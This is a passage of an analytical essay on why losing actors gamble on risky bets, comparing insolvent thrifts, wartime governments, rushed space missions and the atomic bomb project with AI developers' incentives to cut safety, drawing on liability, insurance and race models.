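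Thrifts had also become easier for one person to control. Before April 1982, a federally chartered thrift that issued shares needed at least 400 shareholders, and nobody could own more than 10%. Once the regulator removed these limits, a single owner could collect all the gains from a risky strategy. Many older thrifts belonged to their members and had no shareholders to collect such gains. Studies reviewed by Ben-David and colleagues found that banks took more risk when shareholders had more control over managers, but their own study found little difference between listed and privately held banks in distress.

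Other pressures besides strict supervision may restrain a failing bank. Before the 1991 law required regulators to step in early, distressed banks were already raising their capital ratios by 0.6 to 1 percentage point a year. The law made them rebuild capital faster for a few years. Managers who hoped to keep their jobs or find new ones had reason to be careful, and uninsured depositors and business partners could leave if a bank looked reckless.

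These restraints are weakest when a bank has already lost its capital, can keep attracting insured deposits and answers to a supervisor that cannot or will not act. Gambling is most plausible then, but so are looting and evergreening. Weak supervision can also help solvent banks hide losses. Granja and colleagues found that banks overseen partly by state regulators, who tend to be more lenient, were more likely to relabel their securities in 2021 and 2022 than banks overseen only by national regulators, even after accounting for size.

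## Do losing governments gamble with wars and rushed technology?

A supervisor can close a failing bank, but a government answers to the people who keep its leader in office. Downs and Rocke examine what happens when those people try to control decisions about war. Some leaders in their model are too eager to fight and others too timid. Because citizens know less than the leader, they can't tell whether a war was a sensible risk, so they judge the leader by how it ends.

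The threat of removal discourages leaders from starting bad wars. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives them a reason to continue it when well-informed citizens would end it.

Suppose a war has a 30% chance of quick victory, worth 30 to the country, and a 70% chance of going badly. If it goes badly, the leader can settle at a loss of 20 or fight on. Fighting on brings victory 20% of the time and a loss of 60 otherwise, for an average loss of 42. If citizens dismiss every leader who fails to win, a leader who cares only about staying in office will fight on, because settling means certain removal.

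Citizens could instead keep leaders who settle. Failing wars would then end sooner, but leaders would risk nothing by starting them. The strict rule deters leaders because one who starts this war has a 56% chance of losing office. But it also makes the wars that do start worse. The country loses 5 on average in this war if the leader settles when it goes badly, and about 20 if the leader fights on. The strict rule therefore helps citizens only if it prevents more than three-quarters of such wars. Downs and Rocke also point out that the rule can remove a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky.

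In Goemans and Fey's model, which has no such information gap, the problem is that citizens cannot commit to forgiving a bad outcome. If n people decide the leader's fate by majority, and each supports the leader with probability s, the leader's probability of staying in office is about Φ[√n(s − ½)]. With 200 people and s at 0.4, this probability is 8%. A gamble that is equally likely to raise s to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2 leaves average support unchanged but increases the leader's chance of staying in office to 46%.

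The winning side could prevent the gamble by offering terms that would keep the losing leader in office. Goemans and Fey find that even when the winning side can make such an offer, it will sometimes prefer to let the loser gamble. This happens when the outcome of the war matters more to the loser's supporters than to the winner's.

### Which losing governments fight on?

Leaders who lose a war may also face exile, prison or death. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) argues that the effect of this danger depends on the type of government. Unlike leaders of democracies and dictatorships, leaders of "mixed regimes", in which competing groups share power but exclude much of the population, are likely to lose power and suffer further punishment even after a moderate defeat.

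Suppose a leader values staying in office at 1, losing office at 0, and losing office with further punishment at −1. As before, fighting on offers a 20% chance of victory, but failure now brings punishment under every type of government. The table assumes that a dictator can survive a moderate defeat by suppressing opponents.

| Government | Value to the leader of settling | Value to the leader of fighting on |
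|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0 | −0.6 |
| Dictatorship | 1 | −0.6 |
| Mixed regime | −1 | −0.6 |

Only the leader of the mixed regime keeps fighting. Severe punishment can therefore deter gambling if it follows only the worst defeats, but it encourages gambling if it follows every defeat.

Goemans finds that wars last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides when a mixed regime is losing. His book *War and Punishment* combines statistical analysis with case studies of the First World War. The main example is Germany, where landowners, industrialists and army officers dominated the government even though the Socialists had become the largest party in parliament.

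According to Goemans and Fey, this elite would not accept political reform and hoped to reward the population with land and money taken from the enemy. A peace without such gains could have ended its rule. British leaders could reward their people with the vote instead, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate.

By the end of 1916, German leaders expected to lose a long war. The new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full reparation and an end to the power of Germany's "military caste". On 9 January 1917, Germany chose unrestricted submarine warfare. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed it as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked what position he expected to be in by autumn without it. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg had written on 8 January, "We count upon war with America",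 and the United States declared war in April.

Germany in 1918 is a less clear case of gambling. Russia had left the war, giving Germany an advantage in numbers in France that American troops would soon remove. Attacking that spring may have been the best plan for the country as well as for its leaders. The attacks gained ground, but Germany lost hundreds of thousands of men. In late September, when no promising move remained, the army's leaders told the government to seek an armistice. The admirals planned one last attack on the British fleet, but their sailors mutinied and a revolution followed. The emperor fled into exile, the kind of punishment that Goemans thinks makes such leaders fight on.

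### Did they gamble or misjudge their chances?

German leaders may have known that the submarine campaign was a gamble and still overrated it. The navy wrongly expected to force Britain to negotiate within about five months, before American troops could make a difference. General Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Hindenburg, doubted that submarines could defeat Britain but hoped, also wrongly, that they would sink enough ships to produce a "sensible peace".

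A government that thinks it is losing can also be too pessimistic about its prospects if it doesn't gamble, as Germany's leaders may have been. Russia's monarchy collapsed in March 1917, only two months after they decided on unrestricted submarine warfare. If Germany had kept its submarines under restraint, it might eventually have faced Britain and France without having either Russia or the United States as an enemy.

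Another explanation is that losing governments fight on because they don't trust the enemy to keep a peace agreement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such problems often explain war better than a lack of information does. Goemans and Fey reply that Germany was willing to restore Belgium under certain conditions, even though this would have made a future attack harder to resist. They also doubt that Germany was trying to signal its resolve, since it had tried unrestricted submarine warfare twice and backed down both times.

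One war cannot establish a general pattern, and Goemans and Fey chose a case that may have changed history. Goemans's comparison of regimes is broader, but it doesn't rule out misjudgement as an explanation. Leaders of mixed regimes might fight on because they hear less criticism and so overrate their chances.

Prorok tested the idea on a random sample of civil wars fought between 1980 and 2010, comparing leaders on both sides who were responsible for the war with leaders who were not. The responsible leaders were less likely to end the war or make concessions, and more likely to see it end in an extreme outcome. They were also more likely to be punished if they did badly. These results fit the theory, but people who start wars may also believe more strongly in the cause or in their chances of winning.

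The consequences of losing office seem to matter outside mixed regimes too. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) argues that leaders are more willing to make concessions when losing office is less dangerous, and finds that this danger helps predict which kinds of nondemocratic government get involved in wars. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) concludes that democratic leaders usually avoid disputes but may gamble when at high risk of removal.

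### Rushing people into space

In 1964 the Soviet Union led the United States in human spaceflight, but the Americans were preparing Gemini, a spacecraft for two people. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The Voskhod Three*, the Soviets aimed not to lose their lead. The result was Voskhod 1, which squeezed three men into a capsule designed for one.

Accounts differ on who ordered the capsule's conversion. Space.com's *Voskhod program* quotes the historian Asif Siddiqi, who writes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the chief spacecraft designer, Sergei Korolev, to do it. RussianSpaceWeb calls Khrushchev's role a "popular legend", and Drew Ex Machina's *50 Years Ago Today* says Korolev conceived the plan to preserve the appearance of Soviet dominance.

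To make room, the engineers left out the spacesuits and ejection seats. The rocket meant to pull the capsule away from a failing launcher wasn't ready, so the crew could not have escaped during at least the first 25 seconds of flight. Konstantin Feoktistov, a designer who flew on the mission, later recalled that he and his colleagues had argued that the plan was unsafe until Korolev offered one of them a seat.

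The engineers did add a backup braking rocket and fly an uncrewed test. But in a drop test five weeks before the launch, the parachute hatch failed to open. Even a small air leak would have killed the crew, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The USSR launches world's first space crew*. The cosmonauts took off on 12 October 1964 and landed safely a day later.

By 1967 the Soviet Union was behind in the space race. It had launched nobody for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. Soviet leaders wanted to restore their reputation with a spectacular flight of the new Soyuz spacecraft, in which two crews would dock in orbit and two cosmonauts would move from one craft to the other.

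Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history published by NASA, reports that during preparations engineers found 2,123 defects in the first flight model, and the parachutes failed in two of seven drop tests. The first uncrewed Soyuz to reach orbit, in November 1966, blew itself up on the way down because it was heading for China. The next one burned on the launch pad, and an officer died. The third came down on the frozen Aral Sea with a hole in its base that would have killed a crew.

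In early 1967 most of the designers recommended sending cosmonauts rather than testing the repairs with another uncrewed flight. One department head objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing, but many officials thought that a pilot could have corrected the faults seen in orbit. A government commission reviewed the preparations in March. Siddiqi attributes the decision to send cosmonauts to the apparent American lead and to pressure from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Dmitry Ustinov, a senior party official. The approaching May Day holiday probably added to the pressure.

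There were rumours that Vasily Mishin, Korolev's successor, opposed the launch. Mishin later complained about constant pressure from above, but said that no supervisor would have approved the flight without confidence in their own system. In March, Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of the cosmonauts, had suggested on Polish radio that haste had killed three American astronauts in a recent fire, and that the Soviet programme was not rushed. But a week before the Soyuz launch, he wrote in his diary that "there is no confidence".

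Soyuz 1 took off on 23 April with Vladimir Komarov aboard. One of its solar panels failed to open, leaving it short of power, and officials cancelled the second launch. Komarov managed to bring the craft out of orbit the next day, but its parachutes failed and he died on impact.

The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, suffered from a similar decision. To save time and money, Korolev's team did not build a stand for testing the complete first stage on the ground. NASA tested the first stage of its rival rocket, the Saturn V, this way. All four N1 launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed while the first stage was firing.

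The Americans also took a large risk with Apollo 8. They had reason to hurry in the summer of 1968 because the lunar lander was late, threatening President Kennedy's goal of a landing by the end of the decade, and because American intelligence had warned that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, proposed sending the next Saturn V to the Moon without a lander. NASA's head, James Webb, was reluctant. Thomas Paine, who took over that autumn, gave final approval in November.

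The plan for Apollo 8 skipped an intermediate test and left the crew without a lander, whose engine could have served as a backup. Nobody had flown on a Saturn V, and on its previous launch the rocket had shaken violently and lost two engines. But NASA had tested repairs on the ground, and it waited for Apollo 7 to fly successfully in Earth orbit before committing to the plan. Apollo 8 reached the Moon on 24 December 1968 and returned safely.

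### Fear of a German atomic bomb

Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany was ahead. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the Allies knew little about Germany's progress since then.

This fear encouraged the project to take shortcuts. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor beneath the stands of a sports ground in Chicago, because a strike had delayed the building meant for it outside the city. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, approved the change without consulting the university's president. The reactor worked as Fermi had calculated. It had no radiation shield or cooling system, though he ran it at very low power and had several ways to shut it down.

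A more frightening possibility was an accident by one competitor that harms all of them. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that Teller privately urged the government to delay so that the scientists could do more tests and calculations. The team's calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some of the scientists kept worrying until after the first test in July 1945.

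Emery-Xu and colleagues think that uncertainty about Germany's progress helps explain why the project favoured speed. Still, the team did investigate the worst danger, and its members were not shielded from it, since they would have died with everyone else. If they accepted any risk of it, they must have thought that the risk was extremely small or that a German victory would be almost as bad.

### Being behind and believing it

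The four decisions to hurry rested on different beliefs, which were not equally accurate.

| Decision | What decision-makers believed | How things stood |
|---|---|---|
| Voskhod 1 | The United States would soon take the lead | The Soviet Union was ahead, and Gemini first carried a crew five months later |
| Soyuz 1 | The United States had a large lead | It did, but the fire had stopped its crewed flights, which resumed only in October 1968 |
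| Apollo 8 | The Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon | It was trying to, but never did |
| Atomic bomb | Germany might be ahead | Germany had no large-scale bomb programme after 1942 |

Only the Soyuz decision came from a competitor that was clearly behind. In the other cases, people hurried because they feared a rival would overtake them or had already done so in secret. A competitor may therefore cut safety even while it is ahead, if it expects to lose its lead otherwise.

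The Soviet flights also don't fit the pattern of an actor who takes a risk when behind but would refuse it when ahead. The programme took extreme risks with its crews in 1964, when it led, and again in 1967, when it trailed. This suggests that Soviet officials valued being first so highly that they would take such risks in either position. Secrecy may have helped protect them from the consequences of failure, because the state news agency gave failed Soyuz test flights the same kind of name as ordinary satellites. But it could not hide a cosmonaut's death on a flight they had already announced.

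These cases are famous because they were dramatic, so they are weak evidence of how often governments gamble. They leave out occasions when a trailing government chose caution. In December 1968, the Soviet Union had a chance to send cosmonauts around the Moon before Apollo 8. An uncrewed test craft had lost cabin pressure and crashed the month before, and officials decided not to send a crew, even though the Soviet programme had as much reason to gamble as it had before Soyuz 1.

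We also can't judge from the results whether the risks were worth taking. A mission with a one-in-three chance of disaster succeeds two times out of three, so Voskhod 1's safe return doesn't show that it was a reasonable bet. Apollo 8 is easier to defend because NASA decided in stages and learned things it needed for a landing. It may have been a sound but high-risk investment that NASA could have accepted even without a Soviet rival.

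If false beliefs cause people to hurry, better information might stop them, but it has to arrive in time. By late 1944, an American intelligence mission in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project around then, but almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued even after Germany surrendered. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". (Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this to Roosevelt, but they cite a 1947 issue of Newsweek, and Roosevelt had died in 1945.)

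## What shields an AI developer from the cost of its own failures?

The scientists who tested the first atomic bomb would have died with everyone else if it had ignited the atmosphere. Most accidents that a hasty AI developer could cause would be smaller, and other people would suffer much of the harm. Suppose a developer that trails its rivals releases a system before it has finished testing it, and the system shuts down a power grid. How much of the damage would the developer have to pay for?

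An AI developer may pay nothing if the victims cannot prove what caused their losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks current law is unlikely to hold developers liable for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because it is hard to show who caused them.

A developer's customers may also absorb some of the cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday errors, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, where the agency pays for the error instead of the developer. The developer still has some reason to make its model safer, because customers will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full benefit.

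Contracts can shift the cost of failures back to the developer. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus for the AI company's planned stock market listing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. In practice, a company can cover those losses only up to what it is worth.

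### Harm that exceeds the developer's assets

If damages bankrupt a company, limited liability protects its shareholders from having to pay the rest. A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof, and liability law only partly deters it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

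Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer could halve that chance by running tests that cost $300 million. The tests would prevent $1 billion of harm on average, so they are worth running. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the tests would reduce its expected payments by only $100 million, and it skips them. The tests would save the developer money only if it had more than $30 billion in assets.

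This assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts consider it negligent to skip the tests, a developer that runs them owes nothing, so assets of just over $15 billion are enough to make them worthwhile. Shavell proves that a negligence rule generally leads to proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, but neither rule works on someone with very little to lose. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

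Trout asked which AI developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many start-ups could not. Anthropic has since become much richer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand.

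The table shows how much of the harm a developer could pay for if nobody else had a claim on its money. The middle row uses Anthropic's figure, and the other two use illustrative figures.

| Money available | Harm of $20 billion | Harm of $200 billion | Harm of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $131 billion | 100% | 66% | 7% |
| $500 billion | 100% | 100% | 25% |

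A large enough disaster would make any developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. Other claims on a developer's money also reduce what victims could collect. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing.

### Insurance that stops short of a catastrophe

Insurance can shield a developer by paying claims that the developer would otherwise pay itself. This gives the developer less reason to be careful, unless the insurer checks what it does and sets the premium to match the risk. But developers can currently buy little insurance against large AI accidents.

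*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and to cap the payment for each claim. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe.

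An insurance exclusion does not protect the developer, which must pay for the loss itself if the insurer refuses. The victims bear whatever remains once the developer's assets run out. A lack of insurance therefore leaves a rich developer more exposed and a poor developer's victims uncompensated.

The poor developer may not want cover anyway, for the same reason that Sinn's Californian doctors dropped theirs.

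### Help from larger companies and the state

A supplier may guarantee financing that a developer relies on. In August 2026, Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI*, described reports that the chipmaker Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee for companies set up to finance a huge data centre campus in Ohio that would involve OpenAI. Such a guarantee protects lenders and may help a developer to keep going, but it does not compensate people harmed by an accident.

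Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. Aid to victims does not save the shareholders of the company responsible, but rescuing the company might, if it let them keep their shares. The shareholders would then be in much the same position as the owners of insolvent thrifts that regulators kept open.

No developer can count on this protection. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the company's political risks.

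### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The owner of an insolvent thrift gambled with depositors' money, but a developer funded entirely by shareholders has no creditors to share its losses. In the earlier example of a firm with assets of 90, the owner gained from a bad bet only at the creditors' expense. An owner without debts would refuse the bet because he would bear the whole loss. The shareholders of a developer without debts therefore gain from a bad bet only if the losses fall on people outside the company, such as the victims of an accident.

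The leading developers have little debt of their own. OpenAI reportedly had none at the end of March 2026, according to Smalera. Anthropic had issued notes, a form of debt, but Mowshowitz explains that these have in effect become shares and that the company's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. Google can draw on Alphabet, whose debts were 11.5% of its shareholders' equity in late 2025, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Boom’s Second Act*.

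Suppliers do much of the borrowing. Companies supplying OpenAI with chips, data centres and computing power had borrowed about $96 billion, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by Fortune (2025). One of them, Oracle, had debts nearly four and a half times its equity. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing connected with Anthropic's data centres.

Suppliers depend on developers keeping their promises to buy. Smalera puts OpenAI's purchase commitments at about $665 billion, while *The economics of the AI boom* counts roughly $1.15 trillion over a decade. Suppose a supplier borrows 80 to build a data centre that is worth 100 while a developer rents it, but only 50 if the developer fails. A failure would cost the supplier's shareholders 20 and its lenders 30. A developer without debts can therefore still gamble partly with money its suppliers have borrowed.

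These lenders, unlike insured depositors, have reason to charge for the risk. In November 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which trails the leaders, was arranging to rent chips from a company set up to buy them. *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* (Wirz, 2025) reported that this company might raise $7.5 billion from shareholders and $12.5 billion from lenders, who would get 10.5% interest and be repaid from xAI's rent.

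Shareholders who own many companies are also less exposed to the failure of any one. Suppose a founder's whole fortune is a company worth 100, and a bold plan would leave it worth either 220 or nothing, with equal odds. If the founder values money at its square root, like the cautious owner in the earlier example, he or she refuses, even though the plan is worth 110 on average. A fund that valued money the same way but owned the company and 10,000 of other assets would accept.

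But the fund would refuse a plan with equal odds of 180 or nothing, which is worth only 90 on average. Owning many companies removes a reason for caution without making bad bets attractive. It may also make investors more careful, because a disaster at one company could damage the others they own. An investor with shares in two rivals also gains less when one overtakes the other.

### Running out of money

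An unprofitable AI developer has to keep persuading investors to fund it, whereas a zombie thrift could keep attracting insured deposits. OpenAI found this harder in the autumn of 2026. On 2 November, Tangermann (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* that the company was falling short of its fundraising goals. Three days later, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web.

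OpenAI then raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). The trouble had started before the market's worst day, so that day's fall cannot fully explain it. OpenAI's owners still had an enormous amount to lose. Anthropic's cash left it less exposed, but it had not yet priced its shares when it filed its prospectus on 26 October, and a weak market could reduce what it raises.

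The threat of running out of money can make a developer more or less careful. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm's owners lose its future profits as well as its assets if it fails. The owners may take more care than a judgment-proof firm would if the main danger is a ruinous accident, but less if it is poor business results.

Suppose the developer with assets of $10 billion also expects future profits worth $40 billion. An accident would now cost its owners $50 billion, so halving the 2% risk is worth $500 million to them, and they pay $300 million for the tests. But if the delay also raises the chance of running out of money by one percentage point, it adds an expected loss of $500 million to the price of the tests, and the owners skip them. A falling stock market could make delay more likely to bankrupt the developer by making investors less patient.

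Trout therefore doubts that judgment-proofness is the main problem for leading developers and asks whether Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is an appeal to intuition, but it fits the example. A developer with plenty to lose can still cut back on safety if delay seems more likely to ruin it than an accident does.

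### A disaster that also destroys the developer

Some people at AI companies think their technology could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk above 10% within the next decade. His colleague Samuel Marks said that commercial pressure was one reason companies continued to develop AI.

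People at the developer would suffer such a disaster along with everyone else, so they are not shielded from it in the ordinary sense, though they might still give too little weight to the harm to others. But there is a limit to what they can lose. If they would already lose nearly everything when a rival defeats them, a disaster would not leave them much worse off.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a developer and a disaster is worth zero. If the developer stays careful, it has a 20% chance of winning and otherwise loses to a rival. If it cuts back on safety, it has a 10% chance of disaster and, if it avoids one, a 30% chance of winning.

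| Value of losing to a rival | Value of staying careful | Value of cutting safety |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 68 | 65 |
| 5 | 24 | 30 |

The developer cuts safety only when defeat is almost as bad as disaster.

Defeat may well be as bad as extinction for a company's finances, since bankruptcy and extinction both leave the shares worthless. But the people who run the company would survive a bankruptcy, and many would still be rich. They have reason to risk their own lives only if they greatly value winning or think a rival's victory would be terrible, a view known in race models as enmity.

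### A start-up and a division of a rich company

Two developers that are equally far behind can have very different amounts to lose. Suppose a start-up has $2 billion in assets and $3 billion in expected future profits. The tests in the earlier example would save its owners only $50 million on average, but cost $300 million. A rich company that could pay the full $100 billion would save $1 billion on average, so it would run the tests. It could also lose customers in its other businesses after an accident.

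A rich company can limit its losses from an AI accident by putting its AI work in a separate subsidiary, because corporate law normally caps a parent's loss at what it has invested in the subsidiary. The parent could still lose business if customers blamed it for the accident.

The people running an AI division may also have less to lose than its owners. If they expect the parent company to close the division unless it catches up, they may be as desperate as the founders of a failing start-up. Trout notes that managers usually stay in their jobs for only a few years, which makes it hard to hold them responsible for rare accidents. A rich parent's caution therefore helps only if the people protecting its other businesses can overrule the division.

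Those other businesses can also give a company a reason to hurry. Trout cites a New York Times report from December 2022 that called a new chatbot a "code red" for Google's search business. If a company believes that losing the AI race would destroy its main source of income, its wealth is a weaker reason to be careful.

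## How far behind must an AI developer or state be before cutting safety pays?

A developer's wealth affects how much it would lose in an accident, and its position in the race affects how much it could gain by taking the risk. To compare the two, race models give winning a value of 0, losing a value of −e, and a shared disaster, in which one competitor's accident harms all of them, a value of −1. The number e measures enmity and runs from 0, if a competitor doesn't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

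These values give a simple rule for a single decision. (The rule is plain arithmetic and does not come from any of the published models.) A careful competitor wins with probability p and otherwise loses, so it expects −(1 − p)e. If it cuts safety, it wins with probability q, causes a disaster with probability δ and otherwise loses, so it expects −δ − (1 − q − δ)e. Cutting safety therefore pays if

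(q − p)e > δ(1 − e)

The left side is the value of winning more often, and the right side is the harm from the added disasters, each of which is worse than a defeat by 1 − e. Suppose cutting safety raises a competitor's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. At an enmity of 0.3, this benefits the competitor only if the added risk of disaster is below about 8.6%, while at 0.9 it does so however large the added risk is.

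Being behind affects the rule only indirectly, by changing how much a competitor gains by cutting safety and perhaps how much danger it adds by doing so. The table below assumes that enmity is 0.5, that the rival stays careful, and that cutting safety multiplies a competitor's odds of finishing first by 4.5. The third column assumes that a competitor can cause a disaster only if it finishes first, while the fourth assumes that it runs the same risk wherever it finishes.

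| Chance of finishing first if careful | Chance if it cuts safety and avoids disaster | Largest risk worth taking if only the winner can cause a disaster | Largest risk worth taking if a loser can too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 12% | 11% |
| 50% | 82% | 19% | 18% |
| 25% | 60% | 29% | 22% |
| 10% | 33% | 35% | 18% |
| 2% | 8% | 38% | 6% |

If only the winner can cause a disaster, competitors accept more risk the further behind they are. A competitor with a 2% chance of winning quadruples that chance by cutting safety, and it will rarely cause a disaster because it will still rarely win. If losers can cause disasters too, the same competitor faces the full risk whether or not it wins, for a gain of about six percentage points, so it cuts safety only if the risk is small. Competitors with about a one-in-four chance of winning then accept the most risk.

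With a 15% risk of disaster, anyone whose chance of winning is below 61% gains from cutting safety in the third column, including a slight favourite. In the fourth column, only those with a chance between about 7% and 58% gain. The published models give different results for laggards largely because their assumptions differ about who can cause a disaster.

### When only the winner can cause a disaster

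*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting safety.

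Suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, it adds that amount to the risk of disaster in every race it would have won anyway. But it also overtakes any rival that is slightly stronger. Each of these extra wins is worth se to the team, because with probability s the team's own project succeeds in place of a rival's.

The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain and the loss are equal, which requires

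se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′)

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

s = x / (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, safety is x/1.5. A team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2. The weaker team would cause a disaster 80% of the time if it won, but it scores 0.1 against the stronger team's 0.3, so it loses.

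The weakest teams therefore cut safety most, but the strongest team still wins, so a reckless laggard is dangerous only if its rivals are even weaker. More competitors make each team less careful. In this example, the formula gives every team half as much safety with five teams as with two. But the strongest of five teams is likely to be more capable than the stronger of two, so the total risk can fall if capability matters enough.

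The leader behaves differently if everyone knows everyone's capability. Let Δ be its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. On a scale where success is worth 1 and disaster 0, overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making it worthwhile to overtake, so it chooses the level at which the two are equal:

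s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.25 for losing.

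The leader in this example therefore runs a 60% risk of disaster because of a rival that never overtakes it. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the second team's safety as (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.2 here. Both teams become safer as the lead grows. Once the lead reaches 0.5, equal to the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. At a tie, neither team takes any precautions.

Teams in this model can reduce their safety by any amount, but a government may have to choose between pausing and racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that face this choice over superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every economically important field. A country that races has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Pausing removes that risk but slows the country down.

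The table shows what their formulas give when the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable. Under these conditions, racing against a paused rival multiplies a country's odds by about 4.5. Roussel and colleagues state how bad a disaster is compared with the benefit of winning, which the table expresses as enmity. If a disaster is three times as bad as winning is good, enmity is 0.25.

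| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Mixed cases | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Enmity above 0.39 | From 0.10 to 0.39, both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | Below 0.10 |
| 73% | Above 0.26 | From 0.19 to 0.26, both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | Below 0.19 |
| 88% | Above 0.43 | From 0.22 to 0.43, only the laggard races | Below 0.22 |

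When the gap is wide, there is a range in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Racing raises the laggard's chance of finishing first from 12% to 38%. The frontrunner still pauses because it remains the favourite and would rather accept a higher chance of losing than add a risk of its own.

By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the danger is greatest at a moderate gap, where the frontrunner would win about 79% of the time if both countries made the same choice. Roussel and colleagues, however, describe racing as dominant when the countries are nearly level. At the moderate gap, both countries must race at any enmity above about 0.24. With an enmity of 0.3, two level countries could both pause if each trusted the other to, but at the moderate gap the laggard would race whatever the frontrunner did.

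The further a laggard is behind a paused frontrunner, the more tempted it is to race, because the 15% risk applies only if the laggard wins. The third column of the earlier table shows the same pattern. In this model, a laggard with almost no hope of winning loses nothing by racing. The model also leaves out the resources spent on competing, which lead laggards to quit in ordinary contests.

### When a failed attempt can cause a disaster

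In practice, a competitor can cause an accident without winning. A state might rush an AI system into military use, find that it gives no advantage, and still start a war by mistake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races in which this can happen.

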